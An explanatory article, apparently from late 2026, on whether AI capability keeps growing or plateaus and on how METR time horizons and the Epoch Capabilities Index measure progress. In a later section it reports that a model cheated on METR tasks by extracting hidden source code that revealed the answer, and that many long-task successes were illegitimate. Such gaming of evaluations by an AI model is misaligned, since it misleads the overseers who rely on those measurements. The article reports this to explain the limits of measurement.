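# Does AI progress keep accumulating or level off, and do people keep a role in technical work?

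## What would it mean for AI progress to accumulate or to saturate?

AI progress is the growth over time in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. Forecasters disagree about whether these abilities will keep growing at their recent pace or faster, or will level off. They also disagree about whether people will keep a lasting role in technical work as the tools improve. An answer to one question does not settle the other, though the two are easy to confuse because people who expect AI to stall soon usually expect programmers and scientists to keep their jobs.

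Most of the argument concerns language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes in detail the stages in which developers build one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training rewards successful attempts. It works best where a computer can check success, as with a maths answer or a piece of code. Developers then turn the model into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and lets it take many steps towards a goal. "Compute" is the amount of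 calculation used to train and run a model. For the models that use the most compute, training compute has grown about fivefold a year.

By late 2026 such agents handle long projects with little help. An engineer at the AI company Anthropic started its Claude Fable 5.2 model in an empty folder, and eight days later the model and more than 1,000 subagents it directed had produced a working operating system, the Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Models do worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue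 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Four shapes of growth

Whether AI progress accumulates or saturates can be described by the shape of a curve that plots some measure of ability, y, against time, t. Most of the dispute is about four shapes. Linear growth, y = a + bt, adds the same amount, b, every year.

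Exponential growth, y = a + b·e^(ct), speeds up over time. When a is zero, the quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, so it doubles at fixed intervals. In the usual example, Moore's law, the computing power on a chip doubled about every two years for five decades.

Hyperbolic growth, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), speeds up more sharply. Each doubling of y − a takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the date t₀, when the formula has no finite value. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calls this a "singularity" model in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). A curve like this can arise when growth feeds on itself, for instance if better AI made AI research faster. No real quantity becomes infinite, so even if the curve fit the data perfectly, growth would have to depart from it before t₀.

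Logistic growth, y = K/(1 + A·e^(−rt)), produces an S-shaped curve that rises towards a ceiling, K. Growth is almost exponential while y is small, then slows as y approaches K. The speed of passenger aircraft followed roughly this pattern, climbing quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelling off at about 500 knots.

The table gives one curve of each kind, with the constants chosen so that all four start at 1 and reach 2 after a year.

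| Shape | Formula used | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic | −2 + 12/(4 − t) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | no finite value | – | – |
| Logistic | 100/(1 + 99·e^(−0.703t)) | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 14 | 41 | 92 |

After three years the exponential curve is at 8 and the logistic one is at 7.7, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After ten years the exponential is eleven times the logistic. So a run of exponential growth can't rule out a ceiling, and nobody can tell from the early part of a curve how high a ceiling would be. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its data, since with only the left side of the S, small differences in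 the data produce very different ceilings.

The shape also depends on the scale. The exponential row above becomes a straight line (0, 1, 2, 3) if we plot the number of doublings instead of the quantity itself. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Epoch AI likewise fits its curves to the logarithm of that length, so an "exponential" fit there means that the number of hours grows double-exponentially.

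Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, Lewis argues, we can't say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. Lewis grants that the model with the higher score on a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) is probably better, but we can't tell from the scores how much better. A step from 80% to 90% may be a bigger or smaller gain than one from 40% to 50%. This seems right for "ability" in general. The argument is weaker against forecasts about a named quantity, such as the share of research tasks that an agent finishes unaided, because such a forecast can turn out true or false whatever the right scale for ability may be.

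### Three things that saturation can mean

Someone who reports that AI is saturating may be talking about a test, a method or AI as a whole. People often treat evidence of a plateau in one of these as evidence of a plateau in another.

A test saturates when scores get so close to its maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Leading models score over 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level exam questions, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. Its models still kept getting better at predicting unseen text, with average error falling from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8. METR reached a similar limit with long tasks, and in May 2026 it marked all its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It has since added much longer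 tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe AI capabilities as getting harder to measure even as they improve.

A method saturates when adding more of the same input improves results less and less. The usual worry is that this will happen as models get bigger. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical gains matched the scaling laws, the empirical formulas that link a model's size, data and compute to its prediction error. The International AI Safety Report suggests that extra scale may therefore not bring a proportionate economic return. But one disappointing product is weak evidence that a method has saturated. GPT-5 then beat GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, probably with less training compute. OpenAI also reports that its pretraining results accelerated steeply during 2026, which it attributes mostly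 to long-term research and investment in compute.

A capability plateau is a real slowdown or halt in the improvement of the best AI systems, whichever test or method one looks at. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, developed four scenarios for the International AI Safety Report, one of which is a version of this plateau. In that scenario, AI systems in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but they still need detailed prompting and review and cannot robustly learn new skills. Possible causes include weak returns from larger training runs and better reasoning systems, a shortage of compute, a sharp drop in investment and a lack of new algorithms.

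A test and a method can both saturate while capability does not. Suppose, for example, that a company sells a model that repairs faulty software and tests it on repairs that take a person up to an hour. Each year the company improves the model by making it larger and giving it more reinforcement learning, and records the longest repair the model can usually complete.

| Year | Score on the old test | Gain from a larger model | Gain from reinforcement learning | Longest repair usually completed |
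|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | – | – | 1.0 hours |
| 2 | 92% | ×1.8 | ×1.1 | 2.0 hours |
| 3 | 98% | ×1.3 | ×1.5 | 3.9 hours |
| 4 | 99% | ×1.1 | ×1.8 | 7.6 hours |

The repairs have roughly doubled in length every year, because reinforcement learning became the main source of progress as the gains from model size shrank. By year 4 the test has almost no room left for improvement, and making the model larger adds only a tenth, so a reader who saw just those two columns would conclude that progress was over.

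Such a handover isn't guaranteed. If reinforcement learning faded too and the company had no third method, the last column would also flatten. DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because new sequencing methods kept arriving, whereas antibiotic discovery flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed once researchers had made the easy finds that existing methods could reach. Whether a fading method leads to a plateau therefore depends on whether another one is ready, and much of the disagreement between AI optimists and sceptics is about this.

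Scores can also rise without any improvement in ability if the test questions have leaked into the training data, a problem known as data contamination.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

The second dispute is about technical work, which covers software, mathematics, engineering and scientific research. Asking whether machines will "take over" this work combines several questions, which terms from official statistics help to separate. The international classification of occupations, adopted by a meeting of labour statisticians at the ILO (2007), the UN's labour agency, defines a job as a set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform. An occupation is a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are very similar. For example, fixing one fault in a bank's payment software is a task. The engineer who fixes it also reviews colleagues' code, discusses what to build next and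 answers the phone when the system fails at night. Together, these tasks make up the engineer's job, and the occupation is software development.

Changes at one level do not necessarily carry over to the next. If agents took on all the routine coding at a company, it might employ three engineers instead of five. Each of the three would still have a full job and the occupation would survive, but two jobs would be gone.

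Test results mostly concern tasks rather than whole jobs. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It compares AI with people who have little background on the project, such as new hires; its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity; and most jobs involve dealing with other people and meeting standards that no program can score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, ran a test closer to a job by giving six models real work from Epoch AI, where Hong is a researcher. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

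Another distinction is between automation, where the machine does a task from start to finish, and assistance, where a person still does the task but gets more done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures automation inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A researcher whose job includes both would hand over the monitoring and keep most of the coding.

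METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the effect of AI assistance. In this pilot study, participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups had AI help, this figure is the gain from a better assistant, not the gain over working alone. Assistance can also eliminate jobs. If a speed-up of 1.8 held across a whole job, five researchers could do the work of nine, and the other four would keep their jobs only if there were more research worth paying for.

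### Four combinations of answers

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats AI capability and the displacement of workers as separate uncertainties. Four of its five scenarios fill the four possible combinations. (In the fifth, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.)

| | People mostly keep their roles | Machines displace many people |
|---|---|---|
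| AI progress slows | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
| AI progress continues | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |

Slow Burn suits someone who thinks that current methods are wearing out and that real work is harder than tests suggest. The writer Ramez Naam comes close to the second view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data published by OpenAI and Google, Naam argues that the tasks AI can manage in real research work are far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. This claim is about pace, and Naam still calls AI's real-world capabilities impressive.

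People tend to overlook the Open Frontier combination. It fits the view that existing systems can already do a great deal of paid work and that employers have yet to catch up. Hospitals, for example, often take three to five years to adopt a diagnostic system widely after it matches doctors in research settings. With such delays, jobs could keep disappearing for years after models stop improving.

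Those who expect Augmented Growth think that AI will keep improving and that people will move to the parts of the work it does badly, or to new roles. OpenAI's finding that humans remain central to its research supports this view for now, but it describes one company in one year, and the share of tasks that agents finish alone doubled during that year. Understanding AI raises another possible reason for this view, which is that the skill needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not transfer far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. That would be more reassuring for people who work outside those fields than for mathematicians.

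The view that humans have no lasting advantage in cognitive work fits best with Transformation Economy, in which people drop "out of the loop" for most tasks. *AI 2027*, a scenario that projects runaway AI progress within a few years, is more extreme and closer to Take-Off.

The Government Office for Science attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, which describe the whole labour market. Technical work may well differ from the average. Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning can therefore reward correct ones. Programmers and mathematicians could be in the right-hand column of the table while most other workers were still in the left.

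## How is AI capability tracked over time, and what can the measures not show?

A single benchmark can usually track AI progress for only a few years before it saturates. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the best score on the MMLU exam questions rose from 43.9% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% with GPT-4 in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%. Harder exams have replaced MMLU, but there is no obvious way to tell how much harder they are. Google's Gemini 3.1 scored 44.7% on one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, but that score does not show how far AI had advanced since GPT-4.

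Two measures are meant to put models from many years on one scale. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. (Developers also track how well a model predicts unseen text, but that is only an indirect measure of what it can do.) The time horizon is the better known of the two. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople post screenshots of the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

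### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. One that takes about eight hours is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it to run on graphics chips. Each task comes with clear instructions, and a computer can check the result.

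METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. If nobody attempted or finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

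METR then runs the agent six times on each task, although Alexander Barry gives the usual number as eight in a 2026 METR note on how modelling assumptions affect the results. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated and check that it had a large enough computing budget.

METR feeds the passes and fails into a formula for the chance, p, that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

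p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each model separately, a program searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Similar tasks count for less, so a group of 16 similar tasks has only as much weight as four unrelated ones.

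The same curve gives the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, and that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.6. In the formula's units, β is 0.6/ln 2, or about 0.87. At 80% success the log-odds are ln 4, about 1.39. To get there from 50%, where the log-odds are zero, the task has to be 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter, which is a factor of about five. The 80% horizon is therefore about 24 minutes. The formula gives these chances for the same agent:

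| Length of task for a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

METR estimates the uncertainty by randomly resampling its task groups, tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve to each new sample. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

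The time horizon describes how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In the runs METR examined on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

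### What METR has found

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The first results, released that March, showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The time horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about four minutes for GPT-4, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the paper came out.

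In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, or about seven months, but recent growth looked faster than it had on the old tasks. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 before the update, and every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109. Part of the change came from re-measuring old models. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two trends do not measure quite the same thing.

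METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, double the previous leader's figure. It had first reported 14.5 hours, but then corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated estimates for the strongest models. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein, of METR. Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the original estimate to something like eight or 20 hours.

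Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, which incorporate the correction.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
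| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | 3.1 hours |

The models rank differently depending on the column. Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, because its fitted curve is flatter. The last column probably matters more for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, and there Opus 4.6 barely improves on GPT-5.2.

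The Mythos reading prompted METR to warn in May 2026 about readings above 16 hours, because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would set aside the weeks required.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results. The times given for people to complete the much longer tasks are estimates, so the update doesn't solve the problem of timing people on work that lasts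 weeks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI doesn't need to time anyone. Its index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are at the same time. In the ECI the test-takers are AI models, and each benchmark counts as one question. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

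C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A program chooses all these values together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 73% on one benchmark, while B and C score 27% and 50% on a harder one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, a model that scores 73% is one unit above it, and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it. B is therefore one unit ahead of A, and C is one unit ahead of B, so C is two units ahead of A.

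The data fit any choice of zero and unit for the index equally well, so Epoch AI had to choose both. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the distance between those two models. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as an IQ of 150 doesn't mean that someone is 15% cleverer than a person with an IQ of 130.

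The index also draws on little data compared with tests for people, which may have hundreds of questions, each tried out on thousands of candidates. The ECI uses roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks. Many of the new benchmarks since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, so a model particularly strong in those areas may rise on the index partly because the mix of tests has shifted in its favour.

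METR's formula is nearly the same as Epoch AI's. Replacing C with ln h and D with ln t gives METR's curve, except that the slope varies by model instead of by test. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from AI scores, while METR measures it by how long tasks take people.

### How far the readings move

METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 collection, and had estimated the times for the other 26. Both measured and estimated times are imprecise. Barry found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, since extreme values in noisy data are often extreme partly by chance. This would make the strongest models look better than they are.

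Barry also checked how the result for Opus 4.6 changes with the method of analysis. This result was the most sensitive because Opus 4.6 was the model closest to the limit of the task collection at the time.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | about 12 hours |
| Count every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
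| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Doing better on easy tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. The flatter curve falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and with no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it, it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the careless failures, the curve steepens and the 50% horizon shrinks, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

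Most of the drop from leaving out the public tasks comes from five research engineering problems, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems. Barry considers the noise correction very uncertain and concludes that the mix of tasks in the collection matters more than the choice of curve. Every figure in the table is still within the published interval, but that interval is very wide.

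METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is much more robust than its estimates of individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

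An error that affects all the estimated human times by the same factor would not change the trend. If every estimate were twice too long, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the number of doublings between an old model and a new one the same. An error in only the longest tasks would change the trend. The horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If people could do the long tasks in half the estimated time, there would be one fewer doubling, and each would take 5.4 months. Tom Cunningham, of METR, has raised this possibility, which means that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, a related bias that the public data can't rule out.

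Cheating by models also makes their capability harder to measure. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if such runs count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The problem is not limited to this model. Metavert cites a METR finding that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate on review.

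A company could also raise its score without breaking any rules. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, whose topics were public. Many were cybersecurity contests and machine learning exercises, which AI companies had commercial reasons to train on anyway. Solving one or two more could noticeably lengthen the horizon. This weakens claims about any one model or about which company is ahead, but it is a less convincing explanation of a six-year trend that also appears on other sets of tasks.

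### What well-specified tasks leave out

Even a perfect measurement would describe only the kind of task METR uses. Automatic checking is convenient but strict in some ways and lax in others, and METR has measured what difference this makes on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a patch, a code change meant to fix the problem, and passes if the patched program passes a set of automated tests. In practice, a maintainer, the volunteer or employee who looks after the project, would read the patch and decide whether to accept it.

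METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore reported the AI results as a share of that figure, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

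Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests. The average success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because they broke another part of the program or didn't fix the problem.

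METR doesn't take this as proof that the agents were incapable of better work. They had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise after getting comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Success with maintainers also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but that result mostly disappears when the sample includes only models that led the field at release. So the study is good evidence that a test score overstated how much usable code an agent produced, but weak evidence that the gap was growing.

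Naam suggests a general reason to expect such gaps. Benchmarks that a machine can grade tend to consist of clear-cut problems, because messy ones are hard to grade. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty, since developers can also train on any task that a computer can grade. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time horizon paper, makes this point in a note for METR (2026). He argues that METR would have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do to avoid overestimating real performance.

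Horizons can differ widely between kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that those for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. OpenAI found no link between price and a model's success in a set of freelance programming jobs, even though a job's price should roughly follow the hours of work involved, and Kwa could not explain why.

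METR's method cannot measure high reliability. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, but measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with hardly any faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could succeed on 99% of them, and METR would have to conclude that every model's 99% horizon was zero.

### Does capability have a natural scale?

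More money and better tasks could reduce all of these errors. The earlier objection, that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, would apply even if the tasks were perfect. Recent AI progress looks close to a straight line on the ECI, but for the same models it curves sharply upwards on METR's chart, which has hours on the vertical axis. The two charts put the models in mostly the same order but space them differently, because each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a roughly equal step on the index.

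From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 4.9 to 12.0 hours. If an hour always meant the same amount of capability, this one upgrade in early 2026 would have added more than the whole previous history of computing. The same increase is about 1.3 doublings, compared with around six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Counting in doublings seems more sensible, but nothing in the data shows that it is the correct measure.

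Raw scores on METR's tasks show less progress than time horizons do. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* notes that o3 completed 66% of the tasks, GPT-5 70% and Opus 4.5 75%. That is a gain of nine percentage points in a year, while Opus 4.5 had roughly three times the time horizon of o3.

The post itself goes further and suggests that METR's exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. Its evidence is that putting each model's overall percentage of tasks solved through a logistic curve with a fixed slope reproduces the trend, without any information about which tasks the model solved.

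A METR staff member, speaking personally, replied under the post that the choice of curve does not explain the exponential trend. The trend was still exponential with a cruder straight-line fit. Another reader estimated success rates at each task length without assuming any overall shape, and got wider intervals but a similar trend. The staff member attributed the exponential trend mainly to the roughly even spread of METR's tasks over the logarithm of their length and the roughly steady rise in models' raw scores.

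Changing how a benchmark's tasks are spaced in length changes a model's percentage score but not, in principle, its time horizon. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks that last 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on up to 512, and a model solves every task up to some length, its horizon, and none beyond it. Each extra task solved adds ten points to the score and doubles the horizon, so a steady rise in the score means exponential growth in the horizon. If the ten tasks instead last 1, 2, 3 hours and so on up to 10, a model with a four-hour horizon scores 40% and one with an eight-hour horizon scores 80%, so the same doubling adds 40 points instead of ten.

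The narrow charge fails because the horizon would have stopped rising if models had stopped improving, whatever curve METR used. The post's author conceded much of this in the discussion, and guessed that it would have taken months without progress to break the trend.

One remaining doubt is whether human time is the right measure. A problem slightly beyond a person's skill can easily take them ten times as long as one within it. If human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, exponential growth in the horizon could come from steady growth in ability, and the curve would partly reflect how people work. A "two-hour task" also takes two hours only for a certain kind of worker.

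One of the benchmark's makers answered that the exponential relationship is a real feature of work. A more complex task usually consists of several simpler ones, as a grocery trip consists of driving there, shopping and driving back, so each level of complexity multiplies the time. The same person didn't think that an agent with twice the horizon should feel twice as good. A user would step in half as often, but each intervention would take longer because there would be more code to understand and more complicated failures. For tasks much longer than the horizon, the resulting speed-up might be only about 1.2 times. This seems a fair defence of the measure, but it means that readers can't take general progress straight from the chart.

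*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also gives direct evidence that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. It reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in early 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so some of the growth on the chart in those years probably required little improvement in the models. By the same reasoning, an equally fast doubling since then reflects more improvement than the chart suggests.

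The ECI has a similar problem, because the distances between models on its scale depend on an assumed S-shaped curve. The curve implies that, on every benchmark, going from 27% to 50% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 73%. Other curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Newer tests also seem to separate models more sharply than older ones, which could make steady progress look like a speed-up. METR's collection may produce a similar distortion where its very short tasks give way to longer ones. Both charts bend upwards in 2024, but they may be distorted in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it first appears.

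Kwa makes only limited claims for the time horizon, which answers much of the objection. Kwa argues that the data support a rate of improvement on software and research tasks, and that individual models' horizons matter much less. Another way around the objection is to measure AI's abilities in money. A July 2026 survey by Cunningham, listed in METR's *Notes*, covers ways of comparing agents with people as spending on the agent changes.

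## Is progress steady, speeding up or levelling off?

On the measures that go back far enough to compare, AI has improved faster since 2024 than it did before, and the data up to late 2026 show no clear slowdown. However, the speed-up is clearest in mathematics and programming, and a plateau is hard to detect until progress has nearly reached it.

### Eight curves, tested on later data

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared four measures of progress. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index, built much like the ECI, that combined mathematics benchmarks ranging from competition problems to the research-level questions of FrontierMath. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for machine learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is the time in years.

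| Curve | Formula | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | two separate straight lines | one speed for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | one straight line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | can change once |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | rises very gently |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
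| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | rises in proportion to the growth so far |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | rises without limit as t nears t₀ |

Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

A curve with more adjustable constants will usually fit old data better, whether or not it describes the real trend. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, measured how far the later results fell from the prediction, then added one more observation and repeated this. The main score was the typical error over the six months after the fitted data.

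Suppose an index measured every six months has the values 100, 105, 110, 115, 125 and 135. A straight line through the first four predicts 120 and 125 for the next two, which is too low by 5 and then 10. A line refitted to the first five predicts 129 for the sixth, which is still too low by 6. Repeated errors in the same direction count against the straight line. A curve that bends upwards too sharply would predict values that are too high, and those errors would count against it in the same way.

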